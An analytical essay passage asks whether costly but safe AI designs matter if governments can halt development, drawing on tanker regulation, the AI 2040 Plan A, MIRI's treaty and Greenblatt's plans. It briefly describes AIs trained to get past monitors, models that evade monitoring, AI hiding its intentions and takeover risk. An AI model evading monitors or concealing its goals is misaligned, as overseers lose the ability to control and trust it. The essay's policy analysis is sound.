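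*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. The comparison is unusually fair because both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and owners had strong economic reasons to break either. The equipment was also costly, since separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 a voyage. The industry preferred discharge limits, and shipping states accepted the equipment rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

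To catch a captain dumping oil, somebody usually had to spot it from an aircraft or a ship. The limit on how much oil a tanker could dump over a whole voyage was easier to check, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks to load more oil had almost certainly exceeded it. But inspectors could look for the required equipment in any port and during construction, and they could detain a ship that lacked it, which cost the owner money immediately. Mitchell adds that the equipment rule used existing inspection systems and prevented violations instead of only deterring them. A ship that carries ballast in separate tanks has much less oily water to dump.

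AI chips share many of these features. They are expensive, they need large buildings, and inspectors can have them switched off. Software shares far fewer, because an inspector can't see a model's design by looking at a data centre, and a model doesn't have to call at a port. A developer can remove a safety check by running the same model without it, whereas removing ballast tanks means rebuilding the ship. Making a model non-agentic also doesn't prevent agentic use in the way that separate tanks keep oil out of ballast water. Rules that rely on hardware, such as slow cables or chips that run only approved programs, are more like the rules on tanker equipment.

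Even in shipping, approved equipment doesn't always produce the intended result. Chen argues in *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges* that rules against spreading harmful species in ballast water have left regulators checking certificates instead of the water. A ballast treatment system has to work every time a ship uses it, while a separate tank keeps oil and water apart because of how it is built. A non-agentic model is more like the treatment system, since its safety depends on how people run it.

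The tanker example is also weaker evidence against the objection than it first seems. Governments could require safer ships but couldn't realistically have stopped oil shipping, so the power to require a design clearly didn't bring the power to halt the activity. But they couldn't halt it because the world wanted the oil, and a ban on tankers would have been easy to check. Mitchell's comparison shows that rules about equipment can be easier to check than rules about behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are easier to check than a ban.

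### Licensing within one country

Inspection is much easier when a government regulates its own companies. It can demand documents, enter premises, question staff and prosecute anyone who lies. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site, as Scher and colleagues note. An AI regulator with similar powers could require companies to disclose how they trained a model and could send inspectors to watch how they run it.

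A licensing rule can also make a company show that its system meets the design requirement before selling it, and the regulator can refuse a licence if the evidence is poor. To begin with, the regulator only needs to know which companies sell advanced AI, and it can find them through their advertising.

A narrower rule would be even easier to check. A government could require every AI agent that controls part of the electricity grid to run behind an independent guardrail. Inspectors would visit grid operators and check that the guardrail was working. They wouldn't have to find every chip in the country or know who was training new models. A government could enforce this rule well and still be unable to stop development, because it couldn't detect a secret training run.

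A license for all advanced AI is closer to a halt. The regulator could stop the big companies by refusing every application, although the law might not allow it to refuse a company that met the requirement. It would need to track chips to stop developers who never applied, as it would under a halt. A national rule would work only until foreign developers caught up.

Between rival states, checking a design requirement for all advanced AI takes at least the inspection powers needed to check a halt, and checking that the AI is non-agentic takes considerably more. Governments could reduce the extra work by allowing the safe design only at a single site that both sides watched, keeping its parameters inside and recording every question put to it. They would then have to enforce a halt everywhere else, making sure that nobody was training advanced AI outside the site.

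## What does a costly design add if development can be stopped?

The objection's fourth premise is that a costly design adds little once a regime can stop development. Governments that stopped development everywhere except at one monitored site would still have to decide what to build there, but if the premise is true, their choice would hardly matter. One way to test the premise is to consider a rule that forbids developers to build a more capable system until regulators accept a safety case for it.

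### A halt that becomes a design requirement

This rule, like the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want, amounts to a halt until some design passes. If regulators later accept a safety case for something like Scientist AI, developers may go ahead with only that design. The rule then becomes a design requirement, without governments having to negotiate a new agreement.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a rule of this kind for a single project to build artificial general intelligence. The project would need a safety case before moving to each new stage of development. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. Either technical staff or the leadership could call an emergency pause.

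According to the objection, a halt and a design requirement are alternatives, so a regime that can halt development doesn't need to require a costly design. Under a conditional rule, the halt lasts until a design passes. A costly design might pass years before a less costly one, so the fourth premise is true only if those additional years of halted development don't matter much.

Replacing a halt with a design requirement makes enforcement harder, because inspectors then have to check how developers trained the permitted systems. Regulators also need to see how a design behaves at scale before they can approve it, but the rule forbids anyone to build it at that scale. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would prevent LawZero from training a Scientist AI as large as today's leading models. Regulators could address this by approving a series of gradually larger systems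 and using the results from each as evidence for the next. Formally proven designs would depend less on such trials, though somebody would still have to check that the mathematical model behind the proof accurately described the world.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a regime that could stop AI development but mainly slows it down. The project calls its Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at practically everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

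Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that both sides can audit. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world stops training new models while the two governments negotiate. In the early 2030s, companies start training again under a capability cap, which both governments raise at the same rate. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, they stop almost all further increases in AI's abilities around 2035, when it matches top human experts.

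Kokotajlo explains the purpose of the pause in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At first, people assume the AI systems can't be trusted. Several AIs trained by other companies monitor each one, and researchers train more AIs to get past the monitors, then fix the weaknesses they find. Researchers then study the models and change their training until they seem honest, although nobody can guarantee that they will stay honest in new situations. A huge workforce of these AIs tries to invent designs that are inherently transparent or provably safe. If they fail, governments can keep extending the pause.

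Plan A depends on costly designs. Developers keep AI reasoning readable throughout, even though unreadable reasoning would be more efficient. Kokotajlo suggests it might be five times as efficient, which would make the safety tax on readable reasoning 400%. In the best case, developers later replace today's neural networks with provable systems, for which the tax is unknown. A regime with the power to stop development would therefore rely heavily on costly designs, contrary to the fourth premise. The AI Futures Project adds that many of the further research projects it suggests would be relevant only in a world like Plan A's.

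The plan may not work. Its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%, and even if it did happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a catastrophe at about 15%.

### Paying the tax with more chips

Plan A lets the world keep building data centres, partly so that developers can use safe designs that need more computing. Kokotajlo imagines a safe design that needs ten times as much, a "safety tax" of 900%. If the stock of chips grows tenfold in two years, developers can meet that need by waiting two years. At the same rate of growth, a 400% tax means waiting about 17 months, and a 100% tax about seven. A company that waited this long on its own would lose its lead, but under Plan A its rivals wait too. More chips don't help if the tax consists of human labour or lost abilities.

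A different regime would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo is somewhat sympathetic, but notes that without more chips, a design that needed ten times the computing would slow progress tenfold. A costly design is therefore much easier to use under a regime that limits what people do with chips than under one that limits how many exist.

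Building more chips also makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous, because the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. To reduce this danger, Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could move to seize the other's data centres, but the owner would destroy the chips first. One critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that Canadian voters would welcome thousands of Chinese data centres on those terms. If the remedy failed, the computing power that had made a costly design practical would speed up the race.

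### Why not stay stopped?

The AI Futures Project calls a complete shutdown Plan S and takes it seriously. Its main reason for preferring Plan A is that agreements lapse. Alexander cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined the last one, New START. That treaty was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. He says the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The project thinks even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade.

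Some agreements last longer, such as the Montreal Protocol, which is still in force. But nuclear treaties are probably the better comparison, because a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage, whereas secretly making CFCs earned a country only a little money.

Another reason is that the two governments would never find every chip. The paper estimates that about 1.5% of existing chips could stay hidden, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. That timeline depends on how quickly the computing needed to train an AI to a given ability falls. If it falls threefold each year, the estimate used in MIRI's draft treaty, then after just under four years the hidden chips could do what the entire stock could do at the start. To delay this for ten years, governments would have to keep the yearly reduction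 below about 1.5-fold. If the computing needed keeps falling, a university's computers might also eventually be enough to build dangerous AI, and inspectors can't watch every university.

The possibility of hidden chips is one of the best arguments for having a costly design during a halt. If 1.5% of chips are hidden, the public projects have about 66 times as much computing as a secret project using those chips. Even with a design that needs ten times as much computing for the same result (a 900% tax), they would still have the equivalent of more than six times as much. Their safe systems could then help to find the secret project or defend against it. Without a design they trusted, they would have to leave their extra computing unused. Kokotajlo makes a similar case for continuing to advance slowly, although he concedes that the secret project would get much of its progress by stealing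 from the public ones.

Alexander adds that nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible during a halt, and that safe AI might help prevent them. He thinks this is a reason to wait decades at most. A costly design could be valuable because it could provide some of that help earlier.

### How halts end

A halt can end because governments decide that it is safe to resume development, or because somebody breaks it. A costly design helps much more in the first case, because governments still control what developers may build and can permit the safe design while they keep forbidding ordinary agents. If somebody breaks the halt, companies and countries are competing again, and few of them will voluntarily accept a 100% tax.

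Many people argue that a halt that ends suddenly leaves the original danger in place. Developers return to their earlier methods, possibly with more chips and better algorithms, and may quickly catch up with where they would have been. The world has gained a few years but may have less time to respond to each new advance. A costly design can make a lasting difference only if people have already used it to achieve something that outlasts the halt, such as finding a safe design that isn't costly or building better defences.

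Supporters of Plan A say that MIRI's draft treaty doesn't explain how the halt would end safely. In one online debate, a supporter of the draft replied that the treaty would create an international body that could change the limits. The supporter argued that this body could judge safety cases once researchers produced credible ones, and that people would by then know much more than anyone could put into a plan now. The other side answered that an international body approving new AI systems would be running something very like Plan A.

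They still disagreed about what counts as a credible safety case. The supporter of Plan A would accept one based on control, in which developers show that an AI couldn't do serious damage even if it tried, but complained that the treaty would slow the practical research needed to make one. MIRI's supporters expect a control-based safety case to fail because an AI capable enough to do the hardest safety research would already be too dangerous to trust. As Kokotajlo understands MIRI's view, officials would approve a design that only seemed aligned. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI agrees that people using AI systems to work on alignment would probably reach wrong answers, but he thinks that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut AI down.

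In practice, the two plans are more alike than their names suggest. The AI Futures Project says the best version of Plan S would stop development now and resume it after the world had spent several years planning a safe way forward. MIRI's supporters also expect people to build superintelligence eventually. Both plans therefore need a design that can pass a safety case. MIRI's stricter standard makes a very safe but costly design more valuable, because controlling ordinary agents wouldn't meet it.

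### The case for simply waiting

The fourth premise is most plausible if a halt can last for many decades. Researchers might then find a safe design that is also cheap, and nobody would need the costly one. Governments could also make the halt harder to break. A reader of Plan A suggested destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines needed to build new ones. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else was making progress.

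People could also use the time to make themselves more capable. Supporters hope that genetic selection or editing could produce much more intelligent researchers, who might solve alignment or find a way to do without superintelligence. One supporter, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thinks alignment may be so hard that people today understand it less well than the ancient Greeks understood how to reach the Moon. On that view, a costly design developed by unenhanced people would probably be unsafe.

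One of the plan's authors was more skeptical, because enhanced people might race to build superintelligence and, being cleverer, build it sooner. The author also thought it almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations within 30 years, and very unlikely even within 60. A small group of enhanced researchers would be easier to produce. But if the genetic methods took 20 years to develop and the children another 20 to grow up, the halt would have to last 40 years. If it had a 4% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 20% chance of lasting that long.

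### Would safety research stagnate?

Waiting only helps if researchers make progress in the meantime. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that they probably wouldn't. She pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked mainly on theory and toy experiments. She thought this work had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas. Once researchers had real language models, they learned to train them to be helpful and harmless. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, and false but plausible theories to survive because nobody could test them.

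Belrose's critics replied that the failure of early theory didn't show that the newer methods would succeed. Training a model to behave well may teach it to play a nicer character without changing its goals. Others said nobody had proposed the pause she was attacking, since supporters wanted a temporary stop while governments set up permanent rules. Belrose doubted that a temporary stop would lead to such rules, and she feared that a worldwide halt might require an oppressive global government. If that fear is justified, a costly design also helps by giving governments a reason to end the halt sooner.

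Her argument against a pause is weaker now than it was in 2023. Researchers could keep studying the models that exist when a halt begins, and if it began in 2026, those would include models that can attack real companies and sometimes evade monitoring. They could spend years working out why the models do this. The argument might become stronger again after a decade, when researchers had learned most of what they could from those models.

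Research on some costly designs would also depend more on models than research on others. Mathematicians could work on specifications and proofs with few chips. Scientist AI needs far more computing power, so a strict halt could delay the design that might allow governments to lift the halt.

Kokotajlo partly shares Belrose's worry. He doubts that people could solve alignment without AI help even in ten years, but finds it plausible that they could with help from AI systems trusted to do research. A costly design might provide such systems. A slow, expensive system that could be trusted to propose theories and check arguments would sell poorly in a competitive market, but it would be very useful to a government trying to end a halt in development safely.

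### How long the halt lasts

A simple model shows how the value of a costly design depends on the length of the halt. Suppose people without more advanced AI need 30 years to find a safe design cheap enough to survive competition. With a costly design, they have trustworthy systems after six years, and these triple the speed of research. The remaining 24 years of work then take eight, so the cheap design is ready after 14 years. If the halt has the same chance of collapsing every year, the chances that it lasts long enough are as follows. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

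| Chance of collapse each year | Average length of the halt | Chance it lasts 30 years | Chance it lasts 14 years | Gain from the costly design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 97% | 99% | 2 points |
| 1% | 100 years | 74% | 87% | 13 points |
| 4% | 25 years | 29% | 56% | 27 points |
| 10% | 10 years | 4% | 23% | 19 points |
| 20% | 5 years | Under 1% | 4% | 4 points |

The fourth premise is nearly true for a halt that is almost certain to last, because researchers can wait for the cheap design. It is also nearly true for a very fragile halt, which usually collapses before the costly design has done any good. The premise is wrong between these extremes. In this example, the costly design adds most when the halt can be expected to last about 21 years, which is between the ten years that Plan A warns a halt might last and the 30 years that it says the START treaties lasted.

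The model leaves out some ways a costly design could affect the halt itself. Safe systems that cured diseases would give governments a reason to keep the agreement, but they might also make countries more eager to get ahead. If the design turned out to be unsafe, using it would cause the disaster that the halt was meant to prevent. The model also counts only safety. Even if the halt were certain to last, the costly design would give people useful AI 24 years earlier.

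The gain also depends on when the costly design is ready. If the halt has a 4% chance of collapsing each year, the gain falls from 27 points to 9 when researchers need 20 years to finish the design instead of six. A government can't count on a halt lasting 20 years, so much of the design's benefit depends on research done before the halt begins.

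## How much is research into costly designs worth?

Researchers who develop a costly design before a halt could be doing something else, such as looking for ways to make ordinary AI safe at little extra cost. To compare the two, we need their marginal values. The marginal value of a line of research is how much one more unit of it, say 100 researchers working for a year, raises the chance of a good outcome, averaged over the ways the world may go. If a possible world i has probability pᵢ, and the research raises the chance of success there by gᵢ percentage points, then

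marginal value = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + pₙgₙ

The objection is in effect that every term in this sum is small for costly designs, because they gain little in most worlds, and the worlds where governments can require a design but can't stop development have a probability close to zero.

### An example with four worlds

All the figures in this table are invented.

| World | Probability | Gain from research into competitive designs | Gain from research into costly designs |
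|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 60% | 2 points | 0 points |
| A careful leader | 25% | 4 points | 1 point |
| Design rules without a halt | 10% | 4 points | 15 points |
| A possible halt | 5% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Average over all worlds | | 2.7 points | 2.25 points |

Research into costly designs adds nothing if no one exercises restraint. It adds only a little if the leader is careful, because even a careful leader can't use a costly design for long. Research into competitive designs adds something in every case, but it adds less where a halt is possible, because a halt would give researchers time to find those designs later.

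Research into costly designs is worth five-sixths as much as research into competitive designs, even though about 89% of the value of costly designs comes from two worlds with a combined probability of only 15%. Costly designs therefore matter mainly where binding rules are possible.

Suppose the objection's third premise is true, so any government able to require a design could also stop development. The world with design rules but no halt then can't exist, and we have to reassign its 10% probability. If we think governments would rarely manage either, we add it to "no restraint", which makes competitive designs worth 2.5 points and costly ones 0.75. If we think those governments would manage a halt, we add it to "a possible halt" instead, and costly designs are worth 1.75 points. That last figure depends heavily on the fourth premise, because it would fall from 1.75 to 0.4 if a costly design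 added only 1 point where a halt was possible.

In the original example, the two kinds of research are equally valuable when the probability of design rules without a halt is about 13.5%, with the extra probability taken from "no restraint". Nobody can tell a 10% chance of such rules from a 13.5% chance, so the difference between 2.7 and 2.25 isn't meaningful. At a probability of 1% or 30%, one kind of research would be clearly more valuable than the other.

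### How likely are design rules without a halt?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it fairly likely that governments will pass strong domestic AI laws as AI becomes more disruptive. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he describes a regulator that would require a safety case before each dangerous step in development. Companies would still compete and keep their methods secret from each other. He is much less hopeful about an international version, because a government would have to show its most valuable AI secrets to inspectors who might pass them to a rival.

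The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a more specific rule. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said that we should ban unmonitorable chains of thought now. Governments could impose this design requirement without stopping anything else. Ord also thinks that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are possible, so his support for design rules doesn't come from having given up on a halt.

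National rules work only until foreign developers catch up, so a costly design might add only 5 points under them instead of 15. The probability of national rules would then have to reach about 58% for the two kinds of research to be equally valuable. Carlsmith's optimism about domestic law therefore strengthens the case for research into costly designs only if the countries with such laws have a long lead or can persuade others to follow.

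The example understates the value of research into costly designs in other ways. It assumes that this research never helps make safe AI less costly. If the research added 0.75 points in the world with no restraint, a little over a third of what research into competitive designs adds there, the two totals would be equal. The example also treats the probabilities as fixed, but governments may be more willing to agree on rules if a design is already available.

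The gains are from the next unit of research, so they depend on how much is already being done. AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for cheap safety methods, and they may already have done the easiest work. If that lowered the gains from competitive designs by a sixth, the totals would again be equal. By the same reasoning, it may be worth adding researchers to a field that has only a few, even if most researchers should work elsewhere.

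### Which cost reductions matter most?

In the essay on Arbital, Christiano ranks research by how much it would narrow the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI. He thinks society can probably absorb a 10% gap but not a tenfold one, so he values raising a safe design's efficiency from 10% (a 900% tax) to 90% more than raising it from 1% to 10%, or from 0.001% to 1%. The last of these makes the design a thousand times more efficient, but still only a hundredth as efficient as the unsafe alternative.

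Suppose society has a 70% chance of coping if safe AI designs are 90% efficient, a 10% chance if they are 10% efficient, a 2% chance at 1%, and no chance at 0.001%. (These chances are invented, since Christiano gives none.) Raising efficiency from 10% to 90% then adds 60 percentage points to the chance of coping, while going from 1% to 10% adds 8 and going from 0.001% to 1% adds 2. Christiano also says researchers needn't aim for 100%, because 90% is probably good enough.

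This ranking is a better argument against settling for a costly design than against starting on one. Researchers can't make a design cheaper until they have one that works, and Christiano thinks further improvement is most valuable when a design is at 10% efficiency. If a working design with a 900% tax, or 10% efficiency, had a one-in-five chance of later reaching 90% efficiency, getting it to work would be worth 8 points in itself and up to 12 more as a step towards the cheaper version.

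The value of research into a costly design depends heavily on whether researchers can lower its tax. Scientist AI might become cheaper as they find better ways to approximate the probabilities it needs, while a design that relies on human checkers would become relatively more expensive. If two designs both have a 900% tax today, the one with a plausible way to lower it is worth much more research.

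Christiano's ranking changes if one project is far ahead and AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days or weeks. The most valuable research would then raise a safe design's efficiency from 0.001% to 10%, because 10% might be enough for the leading developer. He thinks such a sudden change is unlikely.

Even then, an extreme tax could use up the lead. If the decisive stage took a month at full speed, the developer would need a lead of more than nine months with a 900% tax, but just over one month with a 100% tax. So even such rapid progress would favour designs with a moderate tax.

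### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts scenarios by political will, or how much governments and companies are prepared to do about the danger. Plan A requires strong international cooperation, which gives the world about ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months, then hands further work to AI systems in a possibly "janky" way.

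Under Plan D, the company's leaders show little interest. A small internal team with limited computing power tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AI systems and to prepare a plausibly safe handover. Under Plan E, hardly anyone is working on the problem, so the priority is to create more political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If the difference is entirely due to political will, making Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan E one point less likely would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points. This is a good reason to work on political will, but not necessarily on the technology Plan A would use.

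Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies are therefore critical. The marginal-value formula helps explain why someone might favour plans that are far from the safest. Research that is useful only under Plan A has little value if Plan A is improbable. And if the risk under Plan A is already 7%, further research can lower it by at most 7 percentage points, whereas a plan with less time leaves more risk to remove. But the risk under Plan A might be that low only because somebody had already developed a costly design for it.

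Greenblatt's lead times also suggest how large a safety tax each plan could sustain. As for a lone leader, dividing the delay a plan allows by the tax gives the amount of ordinary progress it could cover. With a 900% tax, the ten years of Plan A would cover about 13 months of ordinary progress. Plan B's three years would cover four months, Plan C's nine months would cover one month, and a two-month lead would cover about a week.

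An extremely costly design is therefore useful mainly under Plan A. Under Plan C, the leader would do better to keep it for a few critical tasks. The small team in Plan D might do the same, since a costly but trustworthy system could check research produced by less costly ones. But the team couldn't train such a system with its limited computing power, so someone else would need to have built it already.

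Under Plan C, running a costly design also takes time that could go to the handover. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends accepting some risk of losing control at earlier stages to leave more time later for making the handover safe. A company that followed this advice wouldn't want to use its few spare months running a slow design early on. According to the roadmap, a company with a large lead might slow down differently.

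One commenter in an online debate about AI safety was more hopeful about how much people would sacrifice for it. The commenter put the chance that they would accept sacrifices equivalent to a two-year delay at about 50%, and offered the analogy that Google accepts substantial sacrifices for security, such as running 10% slower. Given those odds, the commenter argued that it was worth planning carefully how to use the two years, and thought that using them on the best available safety plans would leave the world much better off.

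If the estimate is right, the world with no restraint should have a much lower probability than the 60% in the example. But a two-year delay would cover only two years of ordinary progress with a 100% tax, and less than three months with a 900% tax. This adds an intermediate goal to Christiano's ranking. Cutting a tax from 900% to 100% wouldn't make a design competitive, but it would let people use the design for nine times as much progress within the same delay.

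Others put more weight on how well a plan would work if governments adopted it. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four possible futures and the conditions for success in each. Barnett and Scher prefer an off switch followed by a halt, which seems to depend on the fewest conditions. Greenblatt's advice and theirs can both be right, because a halt could be the best policy for governments even if a researcher who can't influence them does more good by preparing for a future without a halt.

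### Could the research wait?

If governments stop AI development, researchers will have time, public money and a better idea of which dangers are real, so working on costly designs before then might be wasteful. Ord made a general version of this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, a problem he called nearsightedness. People who start early may therefore work on the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

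Research into Scientist AI could lose its value if developers switch to a kind of AI for which its methods are useless, or if somebody finds a cheaper design that makes it unnecessary.

To include this argument in the example, suppose that early research adds only 3 points where a halt is possible, instead of 10, because people would do most of the work during the halt anyway. The total for costly designs falls from 2.25 to 1.9. The two kinds of research would then be equally valuable if the probability of design rules without a halt were about 16%, up from 13.5%. The change is small because the scenario where a halt is possible has a probability of only 5%.

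The timing argument lowers the total more if the third premise is true and we move the 10% to "a possible halt". Cutting the gain there from 10 points to 3 then reduces the total from 1.75 to 0.7. The argument can also apply to design rules, since requiring a safer design may lead companies to develop it, as the Montreal Protocol did with substitutes for CFCs. If that reduced the gain under design rules from 15 points to 8, and the gain with a possible halt was 3, design rules would need a probability of 35%.

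One reply is that some research can't be hurried. Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where workers must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He was less certain of this effect than of the others, because his examples from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

AI safety research could take much longer. In one rough model, aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, so hiring more people can't bring the total below 25 years. If a halt has a 4% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting that long. A three-year head start would raise the chance of finishing in time to about 41%, and a ten-year head start to 54%. The 25-year figure is only an assumption, but even a much shorter minimum could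 outlast a short halt.

AI systems might shorten the sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens once AI can do AI research. Progress might still be slow if the work has to happen in order, even if the number of researchers grows enormously. But each system could also become more intelligent and better at choosing what to work on. A costly design that officials trusted to do such research would help most if it was ready when a halt began.

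Halts may also be short. Carlsmith expects that restricting computing power could prevent extremely dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it would work for decades, because better algorithms would let secret projects catch up. At the rate of improvement he cites, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up with the leader in a little over two years. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a halt, since fewer people would work on them, with less computing power for experiments.

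If a design takes six years to develop and the halt lasts five, researchers who start when the halt begins won't finish before it ends. If they start three years earlier, people can use the design for the last two years of the halt. Carlsmith also expects the first few years of a halt to be the most valuable for alignment research. Spending them on basic questions that researchers could have answered beforehand would be a waste.

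Early work can also help later researchers choose the right problems. Ord made an exception for specialist research that shows whether a danger is credible or which parts of it deserve attention, and for research that gives a field enough academic standing to attract many more people. A small test of Scientist AI's inference methods could do both. If the methods failed, governments would know not to rely on them in a halt. If they worked, more researchers would learn them and could move quickly once public money arrived. This supports a modest programme of experiments now, but not necessarily trying to build the whole system.

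An early start is worth little if dangerous AI arrives before the research is finished. *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) argues that we should take a wide range of arrival dates seriously, and that foundational research and building a field can have more influence if AI takes longer. This makes up for some of the risk that the work will come too late. A commenter disagrees about the emphasis, giving a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter also thinks that most work has more influence in futures where AI arrives soon, because those are riskier.

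If the reader's dates are right and a costly design takes five years to develop, it will be too late about half the time. Halving its gains in the example would reduce the total from 2.25 points to about 1.1. Competitive methods that developers can apply to existing models would lose less. Short timelines are therefore a stronger reason to prefer competitive designs than the claim that researchers can wait for a halt. They also make it more urgent to find out which costly designs could be ready in two or three years.

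Researchers don't all have to choose the same kind of project. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ord rejects the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and would prefer people to specialise in different time horizons. A mathematician who is good at formal proofs might contribute little to monitoring current models but a lot to a provably safe design, even if the average researcher would do more good by working on monitoring.

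### Preparing for a hard problem

The example divides possible futures by their politics, but the gains also depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith separates these two factors. The *problem profile* is the technical facts that nobody can choose, such as which kinds of training produce deceptive AI and how much performance developers lose by keeping its reasoning readable. The *competence profile* is how well civilisation responds. The overall chance of avoiding disaster is the average of our chances under each problem profile, weighted by how likely that profile is.

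The lowest possible safety tax is part of the problem profile. If the problem is easy, a competitive design exists and researchers may find it. If it's hard, every safe design may be costly, in which case research into competitive ones will fail however much people spend on it. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to strategies that implicitly accept death in that case.

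A hard version of the AI safety problem deserves work in proportion to how likely it is and how much the work would help. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that researchers should prepare for the worst possible case. Making AI safe under every technical assumption might be so difficult that additional effort would do more good elsewhere.

He describes competence mainly as the ability to develop new levels of AI safely, judge how dangerous an AI system is, and refrain from building systems that aren't yet safe. Developers need to keep their most powerful systems within the range they can handle safely. A costly design extends that range, but only for developers who are willing or obliged to stay inside it. It therefore makes coordination more useful, but only a competitive design can make up for a lack of coordination.

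Coordination may also be more likely if the problem is hard, because more accidents and failed safety tests would alarm governments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that every safe design is costly, and that in this case a costly design adds 40 points if governments can impose binding rules. If such rules have a 15% chance whether or not the problem is hard, research on the costly design is worth 1.8 points. If a hard problem raises their chance to 30%, the research is worth 3.6 points. But coordination could instead be less likely when the problem is hard. AI that hides its intentions would make the problem harder and give governments less warning.

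*How hard a problem is alignment* argues that society should pay for alignment research if the problem is about as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money. It also argues that if alignment is impossible, the only rational course is an enforced pause before AI reaches human level. Costly designs would be most useful between these extremes, where researchers can make AI safe but only at a cost that competing companies won't accept.

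Costly designs would be useful if researchers need a first trustworthy system to help them make better ones. A contributor to *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* compares this to a bucket chain, in which each AI helps to align a more capable successor. The first AI must be capable enough to help, and people must already know how to align it. If ordinary systems that capable are too hard to align, a slow or expensive design might be able to start the chain.

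People would still need to recognise good safety work. Another contributor to the same discussion argues that if institutions can't check human safety research even with plenty of time, a long pause will fail too. The same is true of a design requirement, because officials who can't judge a safety case may approve a design that is both costly and unsafe. Better ways of checking safety claims would help with competitive designs, costly designs and halts, so their value depends much less on which of the four worlds we are in.
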